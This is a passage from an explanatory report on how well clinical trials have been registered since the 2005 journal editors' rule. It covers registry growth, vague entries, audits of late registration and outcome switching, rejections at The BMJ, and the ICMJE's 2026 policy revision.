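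The editors' deadline very probably caused most of the summer's rise. It is less clear that it would have worked without the scandals. Zarin said in an interview for *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* (2006) that the public had not understood why registries mattered until the outcry over paroxetine and Vioxx, a Merck painkiller whose dangers the company was accused of hiding. Zarin also said the "avalanche" of registrations began only with the editors' announcement. Zarin was not neutral, since the library that ran the registry also had a seat on the editors' committee, and the study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a member journal. But the counts came from a public database, so other researchers could repeat the searches.

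### "Investigational drug"

A company could register a trial and still tell readers almost nothing about it. The editors had ruled out entries such as "investigational drug", but ClinicalTrials.gov still accepted them, so a doctor searching for every trial of paroxetine would miss any registered that way.

Zarin and colleagues searched the industry records for stock phrases of this kind. Every one they found came from four companies:

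| Company | Vague entries, 20 May | Old entries corrected | New vague entries | Vague entries, 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 119 | 0 | 1 of 184 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 | 6 | 1 | 48 of 232 |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 4 | 14 | 32 of 299 |
| Eli Lilly | 3 of 96 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 232 |
| All other companies | 0 of 1,619 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3,468 |

Vague entries fell from 10 percent of industry's drug and vaccine trials to 2 percent, and Merck accounts for the entire fall in their number. The vague share of Merck's own trials dropped from 91 percent to under 1 percent, while the other three companies' combined total of vague entries rose from 78 in May to 83 in October. Those three companies' percentages fell only because they registered many new trials, most of them with proper names.

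The editors searched the registry on 5 May, and later that month Jeffrey Drazen of the *New England Journal of Medicine* accused Merck, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline of "making a mockery" of transparency. He warned that some journals might avoid publishing their studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Journal Editor Blasts Drug Firms' Trial Data*. Merck and Pfizer replied that they were leaders in promoting the publication of trial data (FDAnews' *Drugmakers Rebut Claim They Are Withholding Trial Data*). All three companies faced the same accusation and threat, but only Merck cleaned up its old entries, perhaps because it was the one facing the Vioxx allegations. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer may also not have expected to publish the trials they left vague, in which case the editors had no leverage over those trials.

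The count of vague entries is also a minimum, because the search did not catch descriptions such as "antibiotic" and Zarin and colleagues accepted a company's serial number as a specific name. Merck supplied only a serial number in 25 of its 119 corrections. A follow-up two years later, *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007), found that fewer than 20 of the registry's 23,367 drug trials still lacked a meaningful name, but a fifth of industry's drug trials listed a serial number. Companies can change these numbers or use several for one drug, and no outside body tracks them. If the drug never reaches the market, readers may be unable to connect its trials.

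This can matter for safety. Six volunteers suffered catastrophic reactions in the first human trial of TGN1412, an immune drug. Zarin and colleagues pointed out that researchers working on related substances can be warned only if somebody knows what the drug was.

### The blank outcome field

The editors also required each registration to state the trial's primary outcome and when it would be measured, but ClinicalTrials.gov let companies leave that field blank. The summer of 2005 was therefore a fairly clean test of what companies would disclose when only the editors required it.

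Companies left the field blank in 637 of the 2,670 trials they registered between the two dates, or 24 percent. The rate varied widely by company. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, Novartis for 8 of 239, and Hoffmann-La Roche for none of 13. Merck, which had done much work on its drug names, filled in the field for only 9 of 46 trials, while GlaxoSmithKline, which had left most of its old vague names unchanged, did so for 63 of 66. Companies evidently had different ideas about which details were sensitive, and a single measure of "compliance" would hide those differences.

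Many of the completed fields were not much use either. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies, leaving out the earliest-stage trials:

| What the entry gave | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only something vague | 17% | "Tolerability" |
| A general area, with no specific measure | 19% | "Severity of symptoms of schizophrenia" |
| A specific measure, with no time | 23% | "No. of hospitalizations" |
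| A time, with no specific measure | 10% | "Tumor response at 3 mo" |
| Both | 31% | "Mortality from any cause at 30 days" |

When records with a blank primary outcome field are counted, only about a fifth of these companies' new records stated a primary outcome precisely enough to check a paper against it. A team that registers "severity of symptoms" can choose among several rating scales after seeing the data, and its paper will still match its registration.

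The blanks became less common, and 88 percent of the trials that companies registered from January 2006 to early 2007 had something in the field. Precise entries have been harder to get. Registry staff check entries for completeness and consistency, ask for a letter of ethics approval and telephone some of the trial sites, but in 2007 they did not see the full research plan, so they could not confirm that an entry matched it.

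Many registered outcomes are still incompletely defined. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026), human raters examined 538 outcomes that investigators had registered in advance for 75 randomised trials, and judged only 12.8 percent to be completely defined. The study's standard is much stricter than the one from 2005, since it also requires investigators to state, for instance, whether they will treat a measurement as a number or sort patients into categories, so the low figure doesn't show that registrations have got worse. In the latest versions of the same trials' records, 74.5 percent of outcomes were completely defined. This is more worrying, because investigators had supplied much of the detail after registering, when some of them may already have seen the data.

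### After the deadline

Part of the September spike was a backlog of older trials, which investigators could only clear once. If the editors had changed people's habits, registrations should have stayed high afterwards, and they did. Zarin and colleagues reported in 2007 that the registry had received an average of 30 new trials a week before September 2005 and 220 a week since. The figure of 30 looks low, because the registry's yearly totals work out at about 60 a week in 2004. The 2006 total works out at about 210 a week, roughly three and a half times the 2004 rate, which is close to the quadrupling Zarin described to the interviewer in 2006.

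The registry held 36,249 studies in January 2007 and more than 40,000 by April. That June, Laine and colleagues wrote, "Three years ago, trial registration was the exception; now it is the rule." They could not prove that registration was now the rule, because nobody knew how many trials were taking place. Zarin had called this the "denominator problem" in a 2005 report to the library's advisers.

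Viergever (2015) partly controlled for growth in research activity by comparing registrations worldwide with the number of published papers on clinical trials. Relative to those papers, registrations grew fivefold between 2004 and 2013, rising especially strongly between 2004 and 2005. More research therefore can't account for most of the growth.

The editors deserve less of the credit for growth after 2007, because a new US law began to require registration of many trials in December of that year. New entries on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 12,549 in 2007 to 17,564 in 2008. By 10 July 2026 the registry held 593,334 studies (Chen, 2026, *Medical Device Clinical Trials on ClinicalTrials.gov by the Numbers*), about 45 times as many as on 20 May 2005.

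## Audits of published trials: late registration and changed outcomes

The growth of the registries shows that investigators registered far more trials after 2005 than before, but not whether they registered each one before the first patient enrolled or whether the eventual paper reported the registered outcomes. Researchers have checked both by auditing individual trials. They usually collect published papers, search the registries for each trial, and compare the registration date with the date enrolment began and the registered outcomes with those in the paper.

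### Registered, but often late

*Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled 40 of these audits, covering 8,773 randomised trials in fields from anaesthesiology to urology. It estimated that investigators had registered 53 percent of the trials. In the 24 audits that recorded dates, investigators had registered only 20 percent of trials prospectively, meaning at or before the enrolment of the first participant.

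The share of trials registered ranged from 21 percent in one audit to 100 percent in another. Investigators registered large trials much more often than small ones. Among physiotherapy trials published in 2009, they had registered 7 of the 10 with at least 500 participants, but only 5 of the 34 with 25 or fewer. Investigators also registered 59 percent of trials with industry funding, compared with 43 percent of the rest.

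These figures are old. Some of the trials began before the editors' rule existed, and practice improved during the period. Trinquart and colleagues estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015. The share registered prospectively rose from 3 percent in 2009 to 21 percent in 2013, though that estimate is based on only seven audits.

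Rheumatology trials show the same trend over a longer period. *Prospective Registration of Trials* (Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,093 randomised trials that were published between 2009 and 2022 and had started enrolling after 2005. Investigators registered 30 percent of them late and never registered another 12 percent. In 2009 only 2 of 15 trials had prospective registration, though that sample is too small to be reliable. By 2022 the figure was 112 of 153, or 73 percent.

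The most recent broad audit, *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025), found even better results. It drew its sample from the files of ethics committees in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada instead of from published papers, and followed 347 randomised trials approved in 2016. Investigators registered 85 percent of them on time and 10 percent late, and did not register 6 percent.

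Some of the gap between 20 percent and 85 percent is real progress, but the samples also differ. The 2025 audit covered four rich countries, left out pilot studies and phase 1 trials, and drew half its trials from industry. Progress seems to have stalled. When the same team audited trials approved in 2012, it found almost the same shares unregistered and registered late as among the 2016 trials. The remaining problem is mostly outside industry. Companies registered 92 percent of their 2016 trials on time, while universities, hospitals and other sponsors registered 77 percent of theirs on time.

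### The editors' own journals

The fairest test of the rule is what the ICMJE's member journals publish. Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, used software to search 10,500 papers from 2,105 journals, all published in 2018. They compared member journals with "following" journals, which say they follow the committee's recommendations but don't belong to it, and with all other journals.

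In member journals, 95.5 percent of papers met the easy requirement of giving a valid registration number, compared with 76.5 percent in journals that had promised to follow the committee and 66 percent elsewhere. Member journals did much worse on timing, with only 61 percent of their registered trials registered prospectively. The figure for journals that had promised to follow the committee was 41 percent, about the same as for the whole sample, so readers could infer almost nothing from that promise about whether a journal's trials had registered on time.

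A 2014 survey of editors, which Al-Durra and colleagues cite, helps explain this. Two thirds of the editors at journals that follow the rule said they would consider a trial that had registered late, and only 18 percent compared submitted papers with the registry.

Member journals had also published 286 trials in the sample that were registered late. The ICMJE treats late registration as an exception, and says that authors should explain the delay in the paper and editors should explain why they accepted it. Authors gave a reason in 8 of the 286 papers, and Al-Durra and colleagues found no published statement from any editor. Fourteen years after the announcement, some of the journals that made the rule were routinely waiving it without telling their readers. Member journals did not always waive it, though. *The BMJ*, for example, has rejected trials because they were registered late.

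The member journals' 20-point lead is hard to interpret. Their editors may have screened out trials that were registered late, or investigators aiming for those journals may have taken more care to register on time. But leading journals also attract large international trials, which tend to be registered on time wherever they are published. The rule does seem to barely reach some fields. Only 15 percent of the registered dental trials had been registered prospectively, and none of the 191 trials had appeared in a member journal.

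The journals of American specialist societies rank below the top general journals, but many doctors rely on them for their own field. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials published in the ten society journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. All ten journals endorsed trial registration. Investigators had left 47 of the trials unregistered and had registered another 99 over 30 days late.

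How late a trial was registered matters more than whether it was late. A team that registers two weeks after its first patient joins a year-long trial has learned nothing yet. But in 67 of those 99 late trials, the investigators registered late enough that they could have seen the primary outcome in their earliest patients and adjusted what they registered, though there is no proof that any of them did. The unregistered trials looked more suspicious, since 89 percent reported favourable results, compared with 64 percent of the registered ones. This could be because investigators publish their unregistered trials mainly when they succeed, though unregistered trials may differ in other ways too.

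Some investigators evidently register only when they are about to publish. Al-Durra and colleagues call this "selective registration bias". In their study, at least 616 of the 4,205 late registrations came in the year before the paper was submitted. These made up 85 percent of the 723 trials registered in that period, but a high percentage is to be expected, because a trial registered so close to submission could be on time only if the team enrolled, treated and followed all its patients and wrote the paper within a year.

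The BMC journals, which openly accept trials registered late, also publish many of them. *When are clinical trials registered?* covers 108 trials that these journals published in 2013. Investigators had registered 72 of them late. They registered 66 of those before submitting the paper, typically about a year after the first patient joined. They may have learned from a journal's instructions that they needed a registration number.

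Late registration satisfies an editor who asks only for a registration number, but it defeats the purpose of the rule because investigators can still leave their failed trials unregistered.

Most investigators who answer surveys give more innocent reasons. In rheumatology, 45 percent of the replies about trials registered late cited a lack of knowledge, usually of the requirement itself. But only 42 of the 365 people Mongin and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and anyone who had delayed registration to hide something would be unlikely to say so.

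### What counts as on time

Audits disagree partly because auditors define "on time" differently. The ICMJE allows no delay after the first patient enrols, while American law allows 21 days. Several auditors allow 30 or even 60 days, reasoning that registries take time to process applications and that editors may overlook a short delay.

In *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, Klatte, Sluka and colleagues (2023) audited all 473 clinical trials that the ethics committee for northwestern and central Switzerland approved from 2016 to 2020. Investigators had registered 432 of them (91 percent), but only 326 (69 percent of all the trials) before the first patient joined. They registered another 45 within the next 30 days, so an auditor who allows that delay would count 371 trials (78 percent) as registered on time.

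The denominator matters just as much. Many auditors can only check dates for trials they have found in a registry, so they leave the unregistered ones out of the calculation. Doing that to the Swiss data produces two more figures from the same trials:

| Share of Swiss trials registered "on time" | No delay allowed | 30 days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all 473 approved trials | 69% | 78% |
| Out of the 432 registered trials | 75% | 86% |

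Both figures for the Swiss, 86 percent and 69 percent, are correct, but the higher one makes them look better.

The same adjustments change the results of the larger audits. Al-Durra and colleagues found that 42 percent of trials were registered prospectively, but this covers only trials whose records they could find. About 3,000 papers gave no registration number. If none of those trials were registered, the share falls to roughly 29 percent. Of the trials registered late, 811 were no more than three weeks late, and allowing that delay would raise the 42 percent to 53 percent.

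Trinquart and colleagues found 20 percent compliance among all published trials and 35 percent among registered trials. This 42 percent is a share of registered trials only, so comparing it with their 20 percent would wrongly suggest that compliance had doubled. Compliance rose from 35 to 42 percent among registered trials, and from 20 to about 29 percent among all published trials.

A month's allowance is probably reasonable for most trials, since few patients reach the primary outcome that quickly. It is less reasonable for a trial that measures, say, pain on the day after an operation. A better test might be whether the team registered before it collected any data on the primary outcome. Al-Durra and colleagues considered this definition, but registries have no separate field for the date when that collection began, so nobody could apply it to thousands of trials.

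### Trials that an audit cannot find

An auditor who samples trials from a registry can learn how many of them investigators registered late, but not how many trials they never registered, because every trial in the sample is registered. An auditor who uses only one registry also misses trials registered elsewhere. ClinicalTrials.gov listed 345 of the 473 Swiss trials. Investigators had registered another 87 elsewhere and had not registered the remaining 41 anywhere.

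Starting from published papers avoids that problem but misses unpublished trials. Speich's team could measure how many, because it had the ethics committees' files. It found no registration for 20 of the 347 trials, and 18 of those 20 had not been published in a journal, so an audit of papers would have found only two. Some of the 20 may never have recruited a patient and so had nothing to report, but the others are the kind of trial that the editors wanted to make public.

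Relying on a registration number in the paper is risky too. Only 29 of the 51 journal papers from the completed Swiss trials gave the number. Trinquart and colleagues therefore excluded audits that had only looked for a number in the paper.

Ethics committees' files come closest to a full list of trials, and they are the best available answer to the "denominator problem" that Zarin described in 2005. But the files are often confidential, so researchers have to negotiate access with each committee, and the resulting audits cover only a few places where committees cooperated.

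Researchers can also use these files to check whether a trial's results became public, which matters more to patients than whether it was registered. Of the trials that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003, 59 percent eventually had public results. For the 2016 trials in Speich and colleagues, which also included British ones, the figure was 80 percent after eight and a half years. The biggest gain came in the years when registration became compulsory. The journals' rule doesn't explain all of the gain, because companies reported most of their results in registries, where laws increasingly required them. Other sponsors posted results there for only 10 percent of their trials.

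The Swiss data also suggest that support from a clinical trials unit helps get trials registered. Investigators without company backing could get this support at the University Hospital Basel, and 103 of the 104 trials that used it were in a registry, compared with 85 percent of other trials without company backing. Well-organised teams are probably more likely to ask for help, so the unit's support may not explain the whole difference.

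### Papers that report something else

Even timely registration does little good if the paper then reports a different outcome without mentioning the change, a practice known as outcome switching.

In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues compared papers with registry entries for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all published in leading journals in 2008. They counted a trial as adequately registered if its investigators registered it before it ended and stated a clear primary outcome. By this fairly generous test, 147 trials, or 46 percent, were adequately registered. In 46 of the 147, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the one in the registry. Mathieu's team could determine the effect of the change in 23 of these trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. This lopsided split would be surprising if investigators had changed outcomes for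 purely practical reasons.

Five psychiatry journals that required prospective registration did no better. Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015) applied the same classification of changes to 181 trials published in these journals between 2009 and 2013 (*Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*). Investigators had registered only 60 on time with a clear primary outcome, and 17 of those 60 papers did not match the current registry entry.

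That left 43 trials with no apparent problems. Scott's team then checked older versions of their registry entries and found that 17 had changed the primary outcome, or when it would be measured, after the trial started. A reviewer who looked only at the current entry would have missed the change. Only 26 of the 181 trials, or 14 percent, had registered on time and kept to their plan.

There is little sign that outcome switching has become rarer. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of 27 studies, found that the primary outcome had changed in a median of 31 percent of trials. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a larger review, searched the literature up to the end of 2019. *Discrepancy review*, which describes a pilot of peer review that compares papers with their registrations,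 reports the larger review's pooled estimates from more than 6,000 publications as 29 to 37 percent for changed primary outcomes and 50 to 75 percent for changed secondary outcomes. The two reviews presumably share many studies, so their agreement is weak evidence about change over time. Rates also vary a lot between individual studies.

Small trials of treatments other than drugs can still be very poorly registered and reported. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, published in 2026, looked at 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Investigators had registered 13 of them prospectively, and 4 of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registration.

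Researchers can have legitimate reasons to change a trial's outcome measure. A measuring device may fail, or new research may show that another scale works better. CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, allows such changes if the paper reports and explains them. Under its latest edition, researchers should also report the registration date, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. This should make late registration easier for readers to notice.

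### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

In autumn 2015, a group at Oxford set out to test whether leading journals would correct undeclared changes to trial outcomes once told about them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group checked all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks. The journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The BMJ*. All five were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals, and their editors had all signed the registration policy by 2007.

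For each trial, the team looked for a plan dated before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not. It then searched the paper for every planned outcome and sent the journal a short letter if any were missing or if the authors had added an outcome without declaring it. Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
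|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Not all of the 23 published letters appeared in print. *The BMJ* published its two as online comments, though it also issued a formal correction to one trial. *Annals* printed only some of its five. *The Lancet* printed 16, after an average of 150 days.

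Only 55 percent of secondary outcomes were reported correctly, a lower share than for primary outcomes. The papers also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that the authors had not declared as new.

Several editors disputed that there was a problem. *JAMA* told Goldacre's team that inaccurate registry entries were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries". The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the registration and protocol themselves. The team had found that this took one to seven hours per trial. *Annals* argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that planning outcomes in advance is important but "is not an altar at which to worship".

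The editors had a reasonable point about how much the discrepancies mattered. The trials in the *New England Journal* had planned about 18 secondary outcomes each, and a short paper can't discuss them all. That journal reported all but one of its primary outcomes correctly, so most of the 20 letters about its trials must have concerned less important matters. The editors of *Annals* also said that the discrepancies they had reviewed would not change how anyone should interpret the trials, and this may well be true of many of those discrepancies.

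The argument about space is weaker, because the same papers reported hundreds of unplanned outcomes. CONSORT also allows authors to depart from a bad plan if they disclose the change, which usually takes a sentence. Some of the editors' rebuttals were mistaken. Editors at the *New England Journal* insisted that a hepatitis C paper included a result that was in fact missing, because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

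Goldacre's team was not a neutral judge of replies to its own criticism, but it published all its coding sheets and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. Also, the low scores for *Annals* and *The BMJ* are based on only eight trials between them.

The replies still matter for judging the 2005 rule, because a registered outcome restrains investigators only if they expect someone to compare it with the paper. Some editors whose journals had required registration regarded the registry as too unreliable to check against, or thought readers should do the checking.

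### Fewer successes in heart trials

If registration stops investigators from picking their best result, successful trials should become rarer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this decline in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on.

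Supporters of registration often cite this result, and there is some evidence that having to declare a primary outcome contributed to it. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on some other measure of heart health. Without a declared primary outcome, those investigators might have presented that measure as the main finding, and the later success rate could have been close to the earlier one. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials had compared treatments against stronger alternatives, and found that about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods.

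But all of the later trials had registered before publication and none of the earlier ones had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which may mean that there were fewer good treatments to test. The trials' goals also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials aimed at an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only about 4 of the later 25 did. The change in goals can't be the whole explanation, because successes among the remaining trials still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

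Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened only around then. Many of them must therefore have enrolled patients before they could register, so they were registered before publication but not prospectively in the editors' sense.

The editors' rule also cannot have caused the drop, because success was already rare before the rule took effect in 2005. Thirteen of the 25 later trials appeared between 2000 and 2004, and only one of those showed a benefit. One of the 12 trials that appeared from 2005 on showed a benefit.

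A low success rate is also fairly common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and the treatment did significantly better on the primary outcome in only 33. Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period would be more persuasive than a before-and-after count, but their results conflict. Gopal's team found more favourable results among unregistered trials, while other studies that Trinquart and colleagues reviewed found no difference.

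## What happened to trials that The BMJ turned away

When one journal rejects a trial under the registration rule and another publishes it, only the first has evidence of the rejection. Audits of published papers therefore can't show what happens when an editor enforces the rule. *The BMJ* gave researchers access to its submissions, and in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) traced 176 trials submitted without proper registration. Journals later published 155 of them.

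*The BMJ* itself published the study. Three of the nine researchers worked for its publisher, as Blanco, Loder and colleagues disclosed in the conference abstract *Factors Associated With Improper Clinical Trial Registration, Registration Deficiencies, and Publication Status*. They had some interest in making other journals look lax, but they released their anonymised data and code, so outsiders can at least repeat the calculations.

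### Flagging and checking

Between 2019 and 2023, *The BMJ*'s editors flagged 287 submitted trials that did not seem to have been registered on time in a registry the ICMJE accepts. Blanco's team checked each one and confirmed 239. About one flag in six was mistaken, even at a journal that takes the rule unusually seriously. Editors had interpreted registration dates differently, and many manuscripts described the registration badly.

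The team used the day investigators first submitted their entry as the registration date, as the ICMJE does, so a slow registry did not count against them. It took the start of enrolment from the manuscript rather than the registry, because earlier researchers had caught investigators changing the registry's start date after registering late, which made the trial appear to have registered on time.

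For comparison, the team drew 239 properly registered trials at random from the same years' submissions. Because the team made the two groups equal in size, the study can't show what share of all submitted trials were registered late. It also leaves out any late registrations that the editors failed to notice.

### Where the trials went

Papers can take years to appear, so the team followed only the 176 improperly registered trials from 2019 to 2021 and looked for publications up to April 2025. Investigators had registered 146 of these trials late and seven only in a registry the ICMJE does not accept. They had not registered the other 23 anywhere.

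Among the trials registered late, the median delay after the first patient enrolled was 193 days, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 538 days. Only about one in ten was shorter than 20 days, so few of these trials would have met the 21-day limit in American law.

One of the 155 published trials appeared in *The BMJ*. Its authors had tried to register it before enrolling anyone, but the registry never recorded the attempt because of a wrong email address. They completed the registration a few days after the first patient joined. The journal accepted this explanation.

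Of the 155 papers, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 disclosed the registration problem. Another ten gave both the registration date and the enrolment date, so a careful reader could have worked it out. The remaining 121 did neither.

In *Characteristics and publication fate of unregistered and retrospectively registered clinical trials*, Loder, Loder and Cook (2018) followed the papers that *The BMJ* rejected for registration problems between June 2013 and the end of 2015.

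| | Loder and colleagues | Blanco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials followed | 70 | 176 |
| Later published | 67 (96%) | 155 (88%) |
| Median impact factor of the journals | 4.97 | 5.39 |
| Papers that admitted the defect | 2 (3%) | 24 (15%) |

Other journals may have become slightly stricter. Blanco's team found a smaller share published than the earlier team did, even though it allowed over three years for the last papers to appear and the earlier team allowed less than two. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

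The increase in candour looks more solid, because a separate sample reached the same level. In *Reporting of retrospective registration in clinical trial publications*, Haslberger, Gestrich and Strech read the papers from 956 late-registered trials led by German university hospitals. Only 5 percent of the papers mentioned the late registration, but 15 percent of those published in 2020 did. Just 20 papers gave a reason, and 14 of those were in *PLOS ONE*, perhaps because its editors asked for one. Journals that belonged to the ICMJE or claimed to follow it had a lower disclosure rate, 2 percent compared with 7 percent elsewhere.

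### Who registers late, and what they tell the editor

Of the 239 improperly registered trials, 45 had no declared source of funding, compared with 11 of the 239 registered on time. Papers with five or fewer authors were also more common in the improperly registered group (31 against 9), as were corresponding authors in Asia (80 against 54). Corresponding authors in Oceania were less common in that group (8 against 22). Each difference persisted after adjustment for the others.

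Trials with 101 to 500 participants were less likely to have a problem than smaller ones. Trials with more than 500 were, if anything, over-represented in the improper group, at 111 against 88, although Blanco and colleagues list larger trials in their summary as less likely to have a problem.

Industry helped to fund only 7 of the 123 trials on Loder and colleagues' full list, which ran to June 2017, and was the sole funder of only one. Blanco's team found no clear difference between industry and other funders, though it had data on only 40 industry trials. The editors wrote their rule after a scandal about drug companies, but at *The BMJ* it now mostly catches academics, many of whom have no compliance department to remind them to register.

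From 2021 the journal's submission form included an optional question about whether the trial was prospectively registered. Researchers submitting 72 late-registered trials answered it, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Some may have feared rejection, but others may have misunderstood the question, because the form did not define "prospectively registered". An author in the earlier study, for instance, argued that late registration did not stop the trial from being a "prospective trial", which is a separate question from when it was registered.

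The explanations that Loder and colleagues collected mostly involve confusion. On one trial, two colleagues each thought the other had registered it. A junior researcher did not press a "submit" button, thinking it was meant to be pressed when the trial ended. One team wrote that it did not know what "retrospective" meant, "but it surely does not apply to us". Several authors thought that ethics approval counted as registration.

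The most common excuse was that the trial had randomised doctors, not patients, and so was not a clinical trial. The confusion is understandable, because under ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*, investigators must register such a trial if they want to know how it affects the doctors' patients, but not if they are only studying the doctors' knowledge or attitudes.

Only 40 of the 123 papers came with an explanation, though, and some authors behaved less innocently after the rejection. Several papers later appeared in other journals with a different enrolment date from the one *The BMJ* had seen. One no longer gave its registration number and was described as an "implementation-effectiveness study" instead of a trial. The next editor would have had trouble spotting these changes, because authors do not have to reveal an earlier rejection. ICMJE (2026) merely calls it "helpful" for them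 to pass on a previous journal's comments.

A few investigators openly state a motive that the rule was meant to counter. Haslberger and colleagues quote a paper whose authors registered their trial once its "results suggested a publication".

### What the refusal cost

The median time from submission at *The BMJ* to publication was 12 months. A quarter of the papers appeared within eight months, and a quarter took more than 19. None of the 67 published papers in the earlier study appeared in a journal with a higher impact factor than *The BMJ*'s. Some papers still reached prominent journals, since a quarter of the later group's journals had impact factors above 10.4.

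It's hard to say how much of this the registration rule caused. *The BMJ* turns down most of the research it receives, so it would have refused many of these trials anyway, and part of the 12 months is ordinary peer review time. To find out, researchers would need to follow the properly registered trials that the journal rejected and see whether they fared any better. Blanco's team used its comparison group only to study who registers late.

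A team with a major trial probably loses a good deal when a leading general journal refuses it, while a team whose paper was unlikely to be accepted loses a few weeks. Neither has much reason to fear that the work will go unpublished or that readers will learn why *The BMJ* rejected it. Refusal did push some investigators to register. Of the 14 initially unregistered trials that were published, five were registered after *The BMJ* received the paper, too late to show whether the investigators had other, less successful trials.

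All this evidence comes from one journal that attracts large trials. The period also includes the start of the covid pandemic, when researchers were in a hurry and some editors may have been more forgiving. Improperly registered submissions peaked at 76 in 2020 and fell to 33 by 2023. Some of that decline reflects fewer submissions, but the odds of improper registration also fell by about a third between 2019–20 and 2021–23.

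### The end of the list of followers

The count of 96 papers in journals "claiming adherence" is based on a list that the ICMJE used to keep on its website. To add a journal, an editor or publisher only had to fill in the ICMJE's *Journal Listing Request Form*, which asked for little more than the journal's name, web address and a contact. The committee warned on the same page that it could not verify the list.

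In April 2025 it stopped maintaining the list. ICMJE gave as its reasons that many of the listed journals did not in fact adhere to the recommendations, that it had no ability to check them, and that predatory publishing was on the rise. (Predatory journals charge authors fees while providing little or no genuine review, and a place on a respected committee's list helps them look legitimate.)

Dropping the list was probably the right decision, since the German data suggest that listed journals were no more likely than others to publish trials registered on time. But it did not make any journal comply. Journals can still claim compliance on their own websites, and researchers have lost a convenient way to find the ones that do and check them. ICMJE cannot penalise journals outside its membership, and it now names only 14 member journals.

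### "Requires" and "recommends"

The committee revised its registration policy in January 2026. Citeline's *January 2026 Disclosure Roundup* (2026), a trade bulletin, summarised the change as a move from "requires" to "recommends", which makes it sound as if registration is now optional. The table compares the April 2025 wording in ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* with the current policy in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*.

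| | April 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insist on registration | The ICMJE "requires, and recommends that all medical journal editors require", it | The ICMJE "recommends that all medical journal editors require" it |
| Deadline | First patient's enrolment; registering by first consent is "best practice" | First patient's "consent for enrollment" |
| Information | 24 fields, none missing or uninformative | The same |
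| Exceptions | Rare, and explained in print | The same |
| Registries the WHO has not approved | No specific instruction to authors | Authors "should" also register in an approved one |

So Citeline was right about the verb, but the committee had always only recommended the rule to other journals, and it still recommends that they *require* registration. The update removed the wording in which the committee stated a requirement of its own. ICMJE (2026) announced the update without giving a reason for this change.

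Dropping the phrase doesn't look like a retreat. Under the policy, authors who fail to register on time still risk having the trial ruled inadmissible "to our journals". Citeline also reported that the committee had not changed its published answers on registration, which make prospective registration a condition for member journals. But the omission is odd when enforcement is already the weak point, and an author disputing a rejection could now quote the softer sentence.

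The new deadline is stricter. Patients usually consent before they are tested for eligibility, so consent can come days or weeks before enrolment. The 2025 text also left "enrolment" undefined, which gave investigators some room to choose a convenient date.

The clause on exceptions gives editors a lot of discretion. They may consider whether the failure to register was probably meant to bias the reporting, or probably did bias it. If they make an exception, the authors must still register the trial. Neither version sets any consequence for leaving out the printed explanations, which authors and editors at member journals almost never supplied in 2018.

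### Tighter checks, or more forgiveness

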